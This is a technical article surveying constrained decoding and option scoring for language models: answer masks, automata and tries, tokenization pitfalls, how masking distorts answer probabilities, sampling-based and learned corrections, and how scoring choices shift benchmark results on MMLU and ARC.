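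Combining two simple rules can lead to a dead end. Suppose the permitted answers are " red" and " turquoise", and a second rule requires more than five characters. Only " turquoise" satisfies both, but by the published rules the first mask also includes " red", because it is on the list and a four-character text could still grow. If greedy decoding picks " red", the next mask is empty, since ending the answer would break the length rule and extending it would break the list rule.

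To fix this, the decoder would have to go back, exclude " red" and try again. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write that LMQL has to backtrack in this way when it can't enforce a rule in advance. According to LMQL's page on constraints, however, greedy decoding ends when validation fails, as it does with any empty mask. The calling program therefore has to check for a failed answer, and the programmer would do better to take " red" off the list.

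A list rule on its own doesn't have this problem. A token stays in the mask only if some entry begins with the resulting text, so the model can always complete that entry, as long as the vocabulary has tokens to spell the rest. The mask is then exact ($M = T_Q$) and never empty. For exact masks, Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that every output that ends with the end-of-text token is in the permitted set. A generation cap can still stop the output before that token, cutting "Stephen Hawking" to "Stephen", which isn't on the list.

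### Compiling the list in advance

LMQL computes each mask during generation. Most later systems do much of this work beforehand by turning the constraint into an automaton, a set of states connected by arrows, each labeled with a character. Each character of the text moves the automaton along the matching arrow, and if no arrow matches, the text breaks the constraint. The current state alone determines what may follow.

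*Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) introduced the method behind the library Outlines. The permitted answers are written as a regular expression, a compact notation for a set of strings. For a fixed list, the expression gives the entries as alternatives. Before generation, the software tests every token in the vocabulary from every state the match can be in and records which tokens fit. During generation, it looks up the record for the current state. The average lookup time doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary, whereas a scan would have to test every token at every step (50,257 for GPT-2).

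Their example is a pattern for decimal numbers with a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the mask excludes only "A". If the model picks ".2", the number has its decimal point, so the next mask allows only "42" and "1". If it picks "1", all four numerical tokens remain available.

For a fixed list, the automaton can be a trie, a tree in which entries share a path until their characters differ. Xu and Bouyarmane show this with "medical_billing", "medical_coding" and "medical_records", which have 44 characters in total but need only 29 nodes. With a toy vocabulary, the first mask allows only "medical" and the second allows "_bill", "_cod" and "_rec". After any of these three, only one token can complete the entry.

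Xu and Bouyarmane also prove that their trie allows the same answers, with the same probabilities, as a general automaton for the same list. The choice of engine therefore affects speed rather than output. They timed their trie against XGrammar and llguidance, using Qwen3-8B's vocabulary. Times to compile the list are in milliseconds, and times to compute one mask are in microseconds.

| Engine | Compiling 1,000 entries (ms) | Compiling 10,000 entries (ms) | One mask, 1,000 entries (µs) | One mask, 10,000 entries (µs) |
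|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trie | 33 | 40 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| XGrammar | 75 | 239 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| llguidance | 3 | 24 | 85 | 141 |

For a single request, all of these times are short compared with one run of the model, which takes about 10 milliseconds. They matter more when a server handles many requests at once. With 128 simultaneous requests, llguidance took 3.7 milliseconds per step to produce its masks, while the trie took 0.01 milliseconds. But llguidance compiles quickly, which is an advantage when the list changes with every request.

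Some tasks need a new list for each input. The 2023 paper on grammar-constrained decoding gives an example in which the model has to identify what "DC" refers to in a sentence about two types of electricity. The program supplies a list of candidates, including "Direct current". Such a list usually has dozens of entries, whereas a single list that worked for every sentence would need about 470,000.

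Compilation also limits the length of lists in commercial services. OpenAI allows up to 1,000 values. Xu and Bouyarmane report that Google's Gemini fails at about 120 values and that Anthropic stops compiling after 180 seconds, which they take to mean a limit of a few hundred values.

Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, also represent the conversion of tokens to characters as an automaton, which they combine with the automaton for the constraint. Their software compiled a multiple-choice constraint about 8,000 times faster than the version of Outlines they tested. In their tests of Google's Gemma models, constraints raised the share of answers in the required format from 9% to 100% for the two-billion-parameter model and from 65% to 100% for the seven-billion-parameter model.

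Grammars for nested formats such as JSON need more than a fixed set of states, because the software has to track which brackets are still open. It keeps them on a stack, which makes the automaton a pushdown automaton. *XGrammar* (2024) reduces the extra work by checking most tokens in advance, since their validity depends only on the current position in the grammar. It checks the rest against the stack during generation. *XGrammar-2* (2026) replaces the pushdown automaton with Earley parsing, a general method for analyzing text by a grammar, because the number of states could grow exponentially for some grammars.

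How a programmer writes a grammar can also affect speed. Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars for the same set of strings always produce the same exact masks, but the work needed to compute them can differ greatly. They compare two grammars that allow any sequence of the letters a and b. The work per token stays constant with one grammar, but with the other, an engine that tracks every possible analysis needs work that grows with the square of the length.

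### Spaces, capitals and overlapping answers

A mask compares text exactly, so small differences between the list and what the model would naturally write can matter. Leading spaces are the most common case. After "considered to be", the natural next token is " positive", with a leading space. If the list contains "positive" without the space, the mask excludes " positive" and leaves only unlikely tokens, such as "positive" or "pos". The text would then read "considered to bepositive".

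In chat models, a special marker separates the user's message from the reply, so the reply normally begins without a space. A programmer who moves a list of permitted answers from a text-completion prompt to a chat prompt should therefore remove any leading spaces from the answers.

Capital letters cause the same kind of trouble. If the examples in a prompt use "Positive" and the list contains "positive", the mask forbids what the model is most likely to write, and the choice depends on the small probabilities of the lower-case labels. Using the same capitalization in the list and the prompt is safest. The programmer can also list both versions and convert the answer to lower case afterwards.

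Overlap is a problem when one permitted answer is the start of another, as "no" is of "not sure". After "no", the mask has to allow both the end-of-text token and "t", which continues toward "not sure". Xu and Bouyarmane handle the pair "get" and "get_user" by marking the end of "get" as a point where the text may either end or continue. Software that stopped at the first match would return "get" whenever the model began "get_user" with the token "get".

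A correct mask can still produce the wrong answer when one entry begins with another. Suppose the list contains "no" and "no opinion", and the model has written "no". It gives a full stop a probability of 0.90, " opinion" 0.02 and the end-of-text token 0.01. The mask removes the full stop because neither entry contains one, and greedy decoding then picks " opinion". The result is a valid answer that the model was very unlikely to give. JSON avoids this problem because every text value is followed by a closing quotation mark, which the model can use to end "no". In a plain list, the programmer can add a full stop to every entry or choose labels that don't overlap.

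Quotation marks also cause problems because many vocabularies have tokens that combine them with neighboring characters. Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024), in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, call a token that spans two elements of a grammar a bridge token. An engine that allows only tokens within a single element forbids bridge tokens even when they would produce valid text, so the model has to use a less likely sequence of tokens. This can change the rest of the output and lower accuracy. They call a method "minimally invasive" if it leaves every valid output of the unconstrained model possible. By their own assessment, LMQL doesn't meet this standard.

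### Prompts that end inside a token

A mask applies only to the model's output, but the fixed text before a hole can also distort the choice. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that ends in "natural language processin". The obvious next letter is "g", but the model Llama 3.2 1B gives it a probability of only 0.002. The tokenizer splits the unfinished word into " process" and "in". In the model's training text, " processing" is always a single token, so the model has learned that "g" almost never follows those two tokens.

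A space at the end of a prompt has the same effect, because the space normally belongs to the next token. Adding one is therefore a poor way to fix an answer list that is missing the leading space in " positive".

Xu and colleagues tested how much this matters by asking models to repeat a sentence or piece of code and giving them the start of the repetition. They compared prompts that ended at a token boundary with prompts that ended inside a token but at a natural boundary, such as the end of a word. In German, for instance, a prompt might end after "Ei" (egg) when the full word is "Eigelb" (egg yolk). The table shows how often Qwen3-32B continued correctly.

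| Prompt and method | Chinese | German | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends at a token boundary | 94% | 89% | 88% |
| Ends inside a token | 15% | 16% | 5% |
| Ends inside a token, with token healing | 99% | 83% | 94% |
| Ends inside a token, with ByteSampler | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Larger models did no better than smaller ones and often did worse. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have learned more thoroughly how the tokenizer usually splits text.

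Without a mask, such errors are often easy to spot. For example, the model may insert an extra space or skip a character. With a permitted answer set, the output is always one of the listed answers, so an error can only change which one is chosen. If a multiple-choice prompt ends with an opening bracket, for instance, "A" may be penalized more than "B" when the vocabulary has a single token for the bracket and "A" but none for the bracket and "B".

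Token healing, which the Guidance library uses, removes the last token of the prompt and requires the new text to begin with the characters it removed. This usually works, but removing one token may not be enough. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2 and the prompt "Hello, worl". Token healing removes only the final "l", and the most probable token beginning with "l" is "l" itself, so the model restores the same token and writes "worlwide". ByteSampler avoids this by considering every sequence of tokens that could cover the prompt, which required about one extra run of the model per prompt in tests.

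For a short list, the programmer can avoid the problem without either tool by ending the prompt after a complete word and moving the space or opening bracket to the start of each permitted answer.

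## How masking changes the probabilities of the permitted answers

A mask built from a list of answers rules out everything else, but it also changes the relative probabilities of the permitted answers because the decoder rescales the remaining probabilities at each token. As a result, the decoder can produce an answer that the model would give far less often than another answer on the list if there were no mask.

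### Rescaling once or at every step

Let $A$ be the permitted answer set and $P(y)$ the probability that the model, running freely, writes exactly the answer $y$ and then stops. $P(y)$ is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, including the end-of-text token. A restriction to the list that kept the proportions between the answers would divide every $P(y)$ by the same number, the total probability of all permitted answers:

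$$P(y \mid A) = \frac{P(y)}{\sum_{y' \in A} P(y')}$$

Masking rescales at every step instead. Let $Z_t(y)$ be the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows at step $t$, when the text so far consists of the first $t-1$ tokens of $y$. The decoder divides each token's probability by this total, so an answer of $n$ tokens ends up with the probability

$$P_{\text{mask}}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{Z_1(y)\,Z_2(y)\cdots Z_n(y)}$$

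This divisor differs from answer to answer. It is smallest for answers that include a step where the model gives nearly all its probability to forbidden tokens, so masking raises the probabilities of those answers the most.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the permitted answers are "positive" and "not sure", and the model always stops after either one. As its first token, the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.30 and "not" 0.50. After "not", it gives "sure" only 0.02, because most of the probability goes to answers such as "not bad", which aren't permitted.

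| | "positive" | "not sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without a mask | 0.30 | 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.01 |
| Allowed total at the first token | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Allowed total at the second token | 1 | 0.02 |
| Rescaled once, over whole answers | 0.30 / 0.31 = 97% | 0.01 / 0.31 = 3% |
| Rescaled at every step | 0.30 / 0.80 = 37.5% | 0.01 / (0.80 × 0.02) = 62.5% |

Without the mask, the model is thirty times as likely to write "positive" as "not sure", but a program that samples under the mask returns "not sure" in most cases, and one that uses greedy decoding returns it every time. Greedy decoding picks "not" because its probability is 0.50, compared with 0.30 for "positive", and the mask then permits only "sure". The output doesn't show that almost all of the probability of "not" came from answers like "not bad".

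Beam search doesn't necessarily help. If it keeps two partial texts at each step, both answers remain until the end, but it returns "positive" only if it ranks them by the model's original probabilities. If it ranks them by the rescaled probabilities, it still returns "not sure".

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) formally defined this problem and demonstrated it with strings of zeros and ones. Its grammar permits 00000 and all sixteen five-digit strings that start with 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works through the simplest version, in which the model picks 0 or 1 with equal probability at each of five steps. All 17 permitted strings are then equally likely, so each should have a probability of 1/17. Under the mask, however, the first digit is 0 half the time, and after that only 00000 is possible. That string gets a probability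 of 1/2, and the other sixteen get 1/32 each.

Park and colleagues also tried the grammar on a real model, Mixtral-8x7B, with a prompt that asked for a binary string ending in 1. Without a mask, about 90% of its strings ended in 1. With the mask, 30% did, because the decoder often started with 0, which left 00000 as the only permitted string.

In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) write that, to their knowledge, the libraries Outlines and XGrammar and OpenAI's interface, which are all common tools, mask one step at a time.

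### The exact correction

The mask treats all allowed tokens alike, whether a permitted answer is almost certain to follow or almost certain not to. The exact correction weights each token by that chance. Let $u$ be the text so far and $h(uv)$ the probability that the model, running freely after $u$ and the token $v$, completes a permitted answer. The correct probability of $v$ is then

$$P(v \mid u, A) = \frac{p(v \mid u)\,h(uv)}{\sum_{v'} p(v' \mid u)\,h(uv')}$$

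Park and colleagues call $h$ the expected future grammaticality. Ordinary masking amounts to replacing $h$ with 1 wherever it is above zero. In the invented example, $h$ is 1 after "positive" and 0.02 after "not", so the weights are 0.30 and 0.01, which give the correct shares of 97% and 3%. In the binary example, $h$ is 1 after the digit 1 but only 1/16 after 0, which gives 0 the required probability of 1/17.

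Alpay and Senturk prove that masking gives the correct probabilities at a step exactly when $h$ is the same for every allowed token. They also prove a limit on the error at a single step, measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. The divergence between the masked and the correct probabilities is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest $h$ to the smallest. In the "not sure" example that ratio is 50, so the limit is 3.9, and the actual divergence is 1.5.

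The problem therefore disappears when every permitted answer is a single, distinct token and the program stops as soon as it has one. The model then can't leave the permitted answers after the first token, so $h$ is 1 for all of them. The hotel-review labels " positive", " neutral" and " negative" meet these conditions, and masking preserves their relative probabilities. Different first tokens alone aren't enough, as "positive" and "not sure" show. Longer answers cause little distortion, though, if the first token almost determines the rest, as the beginning of "turquoise" does.

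Software that waits for the end-of-text token needs a further condition, because $h$ then includes the chance that the model stops after the label. If the model nearly always stops after "negative" but often continues after "positive" (for example, to write "positive overall"), the two labels have different values of $h$ even though each is one token. Whether those continuations should count against "positive" depends on the task. For a classifier they probably shouldn't, in which case the masked result is more useful.

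For a grammar, $h$ is usually impossible to compute exactly because it sums over every legal continuation, and there may be infinitely many. Methods published since 2024 either estimate $h$ or work without it.

### Correcting the probabilities by repeated sampling

The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, in which the model writes freely and any answer that breaks the constraint is discarded and tried again. The surviving answers keep the relative probabilities the model gave them. In the "not sure" example 31% of attempts succeed, so a valid answer takes about three attempts on average. With complex formats, nearly every attempt can fail. When Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, had Llama-3.1-8B write 500 test scripts for the database program SQLite, only two matched their grammar.

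Park and colleagues proposed ASAp, a method that starts as ordinary masking and adjusts its probabilities using its own samples. After each answer, it records how much probability the mask removed at each step and lowers its estimate of $h$ accordingly. Once it has produced "not sure", it has recorded that only 0.02 of the probability after "not" leads to a permitted answer, so it counts "not" as 0.01 instead of 0.50 from then on. In an example this small, one such answer is enough to correct the estimate, but that answer is itself sampled without the correction.

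ASAp learns slowly on larger problems. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from Mistral-7B for each of 36 tasks, most of which asked for a short program. On one task, ASAp produced 1,588 correct samples, compared with 12 for masking. On another, ASAp produced 69 and masking produced 363, because the bias of masking happened to favor the most likely answer. On some tasks, the distribution had hardly improved after all 2,000 samples. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp can avoid each kind of error only after encountering it, and that the number of possible errors grows exponentially with the length of the text.

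Three methods from 2025 need fewer samples. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a technique that improves a sample by a series of random replacements. The software generates an answer $y$ under the mask, generates a rival $y'$, and switches to the rival with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{P(y')\,P_{\text{mask}}(y)}{P(y)\,P_{\text{mask}}(y')}\right\}$$

This version generates every rival answer from scratch, while the others keep a random part of the current answer and rewrite the rest. The software never has to compute the unknown total over all permitted answers, because it cancels out of the fraction. In the invented example, a switch from "not sure" to "positive" is always accepted, while the reverse has only a 2% chance of being accepted. After ten rounds, the probability of "not sure" has fallen from 62.5% to 3.7%, close to the correct 3.2%. This method requires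 generating eleven answers for every one that the program uses.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues tested the method on fuzzing, in which software searches for bugs by running a program on many varied inputs. Starting from 100 SQLite scripts, the fuzzer reached 28.3% of the program's branches when the scripts came from plain masking and 33.7% when they came from ten rounds of correction. But the version that reached the most branches was furthest from the correct distribution, so matching the model's probabilities more closely didn't always produce better test inputs.

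*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) builds on sequential Monte Carlo, which extends several partial answers in parallel. In the standard form that Dang and colleagues describe, the software multiplies each partial answer's weight at every step by the total probability of the tokens that the mask allowed. It then copies partial answers with high weights and drops those with low ones. Of ten answers in the invented example, an average of 6.25 would be "not sure", with a weight of 0.016 each, and 3.75 would be "positive", with a weight of 0.80 each. The combined weights are 0.1 and 3.0, which is the correct ratio of one to thirty. Lipkin and colleagues' method, AWRS, also avoids checking the whole vocabulary at each step by drawing a token, testing it and drawing again if the constraint forbids it.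 The better a model already keeps to the format, the fewer tests this takes, so the method runs faster with more capable models.

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) improves on rejection sampling with a method called CARS. CARS also lets the model write freely, but after each attempt it rules out, for all later attempts, every forbidden token at every point the attempt passed through. If the first attempt in the invented example is "good", CARS rules out every first token except "positive" and "not", which raises the success rate from 31% to 39%. After an attempt that starts with "not", it also rules out every continuation of "not" except "sure", and every later attempt succeeds. Accepted answers follow the correct distribution exactly, starting with the first.

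Parys and colleagues compared these methods on 1,034 questions that a model had to translate into SQL, the standard language for database queries. An answer counted as correct if the query returned the right data. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Correct queries | Generated answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Rejection sampling | 57.6% | 2.06 |
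| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 56.9% | 10.00 |
| AWRS | 56.7% | 10.00 |

The four corrected methods are within about one point of one another, which is no more than the variation between repeated trials, and all of them beat masking by at least four points. The distortion therefore reduced accuracy on this task. Even crude checking and retrying recovered the loss, using about twice the computation, because the model wrote valid SQL about half the time anyway.

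CARS struggles when a violation appears only late in the text, because each failed attempt then rules out very little. When the prompt for the SQLite scripts included the grammar, CARS couldn't produce 100 valid scripts from the Qwen models in 2,000 attempts. A program that needs an answer every time would have to use masking instead in such cases.

### Learning the correction in advance

All of these methods require extra computation while the user waits. In August 2026, Özgü and colleagues moved most of it to a preparatory stage. Their tool, SHIM, uses two pieces of information that masking software already has, the parser's position in the grammar and the part of a word or symbol that the model has written so far. In the preparatory stage, they let the model write 1,000 answers without a mask and mark the valid ones. A small statistical model then learns to predict $h$ from the position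 in the grammar and the possible next token. During decoding, SHIM multiplies the probability of each allowed token by this prediction before rescaling.

Özgü and colleagues measured the distance from the correct distribution on 14 grammars for small programming problems, using Mistral-7B. The table shows their figures averaged over the grammars.

| Method | Mean KL divergence | Seconds per answer |
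|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM with a small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM with logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM that uses only the next token | 0.129 | 2.45 |

Logistic regression, the simpler of the two full versions, beat masking on 12 of the 14 grammars and took less time, probably because it led to shorter answers. The limit of 100 samples puts ASAp at a disadvantage, since it can need thousands to approach the correct distribution. The SQL evidence covers just four queries, and on the only one that combined two tables, plain masking remained closest to the correct distribution. Özgü and colleagues didn't measure how many answers were correct, so any gain in accuracy is unknown. Preparation takes only minutes but has to be repeated for every grammar and model, so SHIM is unsuitable for lists that change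 with each request.

Dang and colleagues also prepare in advance by training a much simpler statistical model to imitate the language model. Because $h$ is easy to compute for the simple model, they can use it to steer sequential Monte Carlo, which then needs far fewer parallel answers. Their mask also accounts for the generation cap by forbidding any token after which the answer could no longer be completed within it. An ordinary mask ignores the cap, so a model can keep opening brackets until no room is left to close them. The method requires a constraint that a finite automaton can express, such as a fixed list, so it can't enforce the full grammar of SQL.

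Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, change the language model itself. They describe the same problem as the "not sure" example, using a case where the model's most probable words, "great" and "huge", aren't allowed. Greedy decoding then picks "real" and ends with "real disaster", when the right answer was "major success". Their method generates several valid answers to each training input and rewards the model according to how probable the whole answer is under the original model and how well that model could reconstruct the input from it. This requires no answer key. After training, the program uses ordinary greedy decoding with a mask, with no extra computation per answer.

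Tuccio and colleagues tested three Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, on three tasks. Scores rose for every model on every task, by 9.8 points on average. The largest gain, 22.8 points, came from the smallest model translating English into a written notation for sign language. On sorting scientific abstracts into fields and subfields, the task most like choosing from a list, scores rose by 1.0, 5.0 and 8.2 points from the smallest model to the largest. On finding names in text, beam search with the untrained model still did better than greedy decoding with the trained model (85.7 against 78.7 for the largest model).

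The second reward favors informative answers whatever their original probability, so training can improve the model beyond undoing the distortion from masking. These gains therefore don't measure how much damage masking had done. The method is also the hardest to apply, since it needs access to the model's weights and retraining for every new grammar.

### Why a short list is the easy case

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the sum in the denominator of the correct formula, which runs over every text that the grammar permits. For a list of two answers, that sum has only two terms. The software can append each answer to the prompt and multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer's tokens. In the invented example, it gets 0.30 and 0.01 and picks "positive". It doesn't have to choose between "positive" and "not" before computing the probabilities of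 the tokens that follow, and it needs no estimates, repeated samples or training.

This is option scoring, which LMQL's distribution clause performs. It takes one run of the model for each answer, so it suits a list of five labels much better than one of 10,000. It also tends to favour shorter answers, because a longer answer's score is the product of more probabilities. The software must have access to the model's probabilities. If a hosted service doesn't provide them, the programmer can still avoid most of the distortion by choosing single-token labels, such as "unclear" in place of "not sure" if the model's vocabulary has "unclear" as one token.

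## Scoring the permitted answers by their probability

Option scoring compares whole answers, so it avoids the distortion that masking introduces at each step. LMQL's distribution clause divides each answer's probability by the total for the list, so they sum to one. Evaluation harnesses also score options on multiple-choice benchmarks, where they usually keep only the most probable answer and compare it with the answer key.

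### From token probabilities to a distribution

For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the score is the sum

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, but it avoids products too small for a computer to store accurately. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the best answer is the one whose score is closest to zero. The model can score all the tokens of an answer in one run, whatever its length, because the software already has them.

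The formula leaves out the end-of-text token, so an answer's probability includes the probability of every longer text that begins with it. If a list contains both "no" and "no opinion", "no" always scores at least as high as "no opinion".

In LMQL's hotel-review example, the 99.9% probability for " positive" mainly measures how well the label fits the analysis the model has just written. LMQL's documentation presents the figure as the model's confidence in its classification, but it doesn't measure how often the model would write a different analysis and reach a different verdict.

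The clause applies only to the last hole, so a programmer who wants both the probabilities and a follow-up question that depends on the label needs a second program.

### One benchmark, three implementations

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. One question is about how glucose gets into a muscle cell, and the correct option is "A. via protein transporters called GLUT4." A harness can score such a question by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D, by comparing the probabilities of the full answers, or by letting the model write a reply and looking for a letter in it.

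In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the evaluation code. Meta had adapted the code of the benchmark's creators, which scored the answer letters. Stanford's HELM harness had the model generate a letter. EleutherAI's harness, which the leaderboard used, scored each letter together with the text of its option. The table shows the share of correct answers for five of the eight models that Hugging Face tested with all three implementations.

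| Model | Letter scored (original code) | Letter generated (HELM) | Letter and text scored (EleutherAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by seven or eight points under two of the implementations and trailed it by four under the third. The two weakest models in the table scored close to the 0.25 expected from guessing when they had to give a letter, and clearly above it when the harness scored the full answers. The scoring rule may not account for the whole gap, because the prompts also differed slightly. For example, EleutherAI's left out the line naming the subject.

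EleutherAI's contributors then changed their harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began to rerun the leaderboard with it.

### Correcting for length

Option scoring favors short answers, and this can decide the result. If option A has two tokens with log-probabilities of −1.5 each, and option B has six tokens at −0.7 each, A wins with a total of −3.0 against −4.2, even though B's tokens are more probable on average.

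| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | −3.0 | −4.2 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| Average per token | −1.5 | −0.7 |

The model is more likely to write A, so summing the log-probabilities selects A. Averaging them per token selects B instead, because B's tokens are more predictable on average. Which score better measures the model's knowledge depends on the questions.

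Averaging can also overcorrect by favoring options with predictable endings, such as long names and stock phrases. If option A ended with four more tokens to which the model assigned probability 1, its sum would stay at −3.0, but its average would rise to −0.5 and A would be selected.

Tokenizers split text differently, so the same answer can get a different correction for each model. Some harnesses, including EleutherAI's, therefore divide by the number of characters instead. But on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, this gives "yes" a small advantage because it has one more letter than "no".

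### Different wordings of the same answer

A model can also give an option a low probability because it would word the same idea differently. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a question about what someone who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible choice, but a model is much more likely to write "Bathtub", which isn't an option. The scoring ignores the probability of "Bathtub", and "Puddle" may score highest because it is a common word with few synonyms.

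Their remedy is to divide each answer's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt $u$, which has the form of the task but not the question:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid u)}$$

The neutral prompt for this benchmark, CommonsenseQA, is "? the answer is:". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Puddle" has a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.001 after the neutral prompt, while "Whirlpool bath" has 0.001 and 0.00001. "Puddle" is the more probable answer after the question, but the corrected score picks "Whirlpool bath" because the question makes it a hundred times more probable and only doubles the probability of "Puddle".

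Holtzman and colleagues compared the methods on more than a dozen benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the largest GPT-3 model on five of them.

| Benchmark | Uncorrected | Average per token | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
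| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The neutral prompt raised the OpenBookQA score by almost 25 points and lowered the ARC-Easy score by 10. No method was best on all five benchmarks, so a score on full answers means little unless it is reported with the correction used.

Dividing by the neutral probability also introduces a bias. An answer that fits many different questions has a high neutral probability, so it gets a lower score even when it is right (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*).

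### Probability that lies off the list

Suppose that after "Answer:" a model gives A a probability of 4%, B 2%, and C and D 1% each. Dividing by their total of 8% turns these into 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%. This hides the 92% of the probability that was on other tokens and makes the output look like a moderately confident choice of A. Those other tokens might have begun "The answer is B", a chain of reasoning or a refusal, and the reported distribution would be the same in each case.

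Hugging Face illustrates the effect on a benchmark score with a model whose most probable next word is "Zygote", which isn't one of the options. The original MMLU code gives the model the point if the correct letter is the most probable of the four, while HELM gives it no point because it generates "Zygote".

Wiegreffe and colleagues derive a simple test for whether other wordings could have changed the result. Let $M$ be the total probability of the listed answers, $P_1$ the probability of the top answer and $P_2$ that of the runner-up. Other wordings can't change the choice if

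$$1 - M < P_1 - P_2$$

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be only 0.45. In the example with the four letters, answers outside the list have a total probability of 0.92 and A leads by just 0.02, so the test can't rule out a different winner. A harness could run this check on every question without running the model again, because it already has all the probabilities.

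Listing the options in the prompt moves most of the probability onto them. When Wiegreffe and colleagues gave models the options from MMLU without the question, the listed answers received 67% of the probability on average, compared with 0% when the prompt contained neither the options nor the question. Adding the question raised this share by only 3 percentage points but raised accuracy by 12. The share therefore mostly shows that the model is following the format.

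A larger share didn't always bring better answers. Across different prompts, it rose and fell almost exactly with accuracy for two models trained to follow instructions, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003. For GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, which are base models, trained only to continue text, accuracy tended to fall as the share rose, and was highest when the prompt contained only the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the options out of the prompt and correcting the probabilities for base models. For instruction-trained models, they recommend listing the options with letters and leaving the probabilities uncorrected, since correcting them with the neutral prompt usually made the strongest models less accurate.

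### OLMES, a proposed standard

Because so many scoring choices were defensible, published scores for the same model and benchmark differed. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 60.2% on the Open LLM Leaderboard and 78.6% in Meta's own documentation, both with 25 solved examples in the prompt. The leaderboard had scored the full answers, while Meta had scored the answer letters. Llama 3 8B was therefore only 0.8 points ahead of Llama 2 13B on the leaderboard, but 11 points ahead in Meta's figures.

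OLMES fixes these choices for ten benchmarks, along with the prompts and five solved examples for each. It requires two runs for every model, one that scores the letters and one that scores the full answers without showing the model the list of options, and counts the better result. For the full answers, OLMES also fixes the correction for each benchmark. It uses the neutral prompt where the answers are unusual phrases, as in CommonsenseQA, divides by the number of characters for most of the others, and applies no correction for BoolQ. On average, these fixed choices lower scores by at most 1.1 points compared with choosing the best correction for each model.

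Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest scored close to chance when they had to give a letter, but higher on the full answers. Llama 3 70B got 93.7% with letters and only 69.0% with full answers. Scoring each answer separately limits accuracy, because a model that can't see the other options can't judge "none of the above". OLMo 7B began to answer by letter only after about 400 billion tokens of training, so letter scores before then would not have shown what it had learned.

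The OLMES standard puts a space before each letter in the list of options, so that the letter in the list and the letter in the answer are the same token.

Keeping the better of two results favors models whose two scores happen to vary more, but the alternatives are worse when one table includes both weak and strong models. A more serious limitation is that OLMES covers only base models, scored without reasoning text, while most people use chat models.

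### When the first token isn't the answer

Such models often begin with "Sure" or a restatement of the question, but letter scoring compares the letters as if one of them had to come first. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, checked whether the highest-scoring letter matched the answer the model then gave. They told six models to reply with a single letter but let them write freely, and used a trained classifier to identify the chosen option in the text. The table shows their results on MMLU.

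| Model | Letter and text disagree | Correct by letter score | Correct by written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
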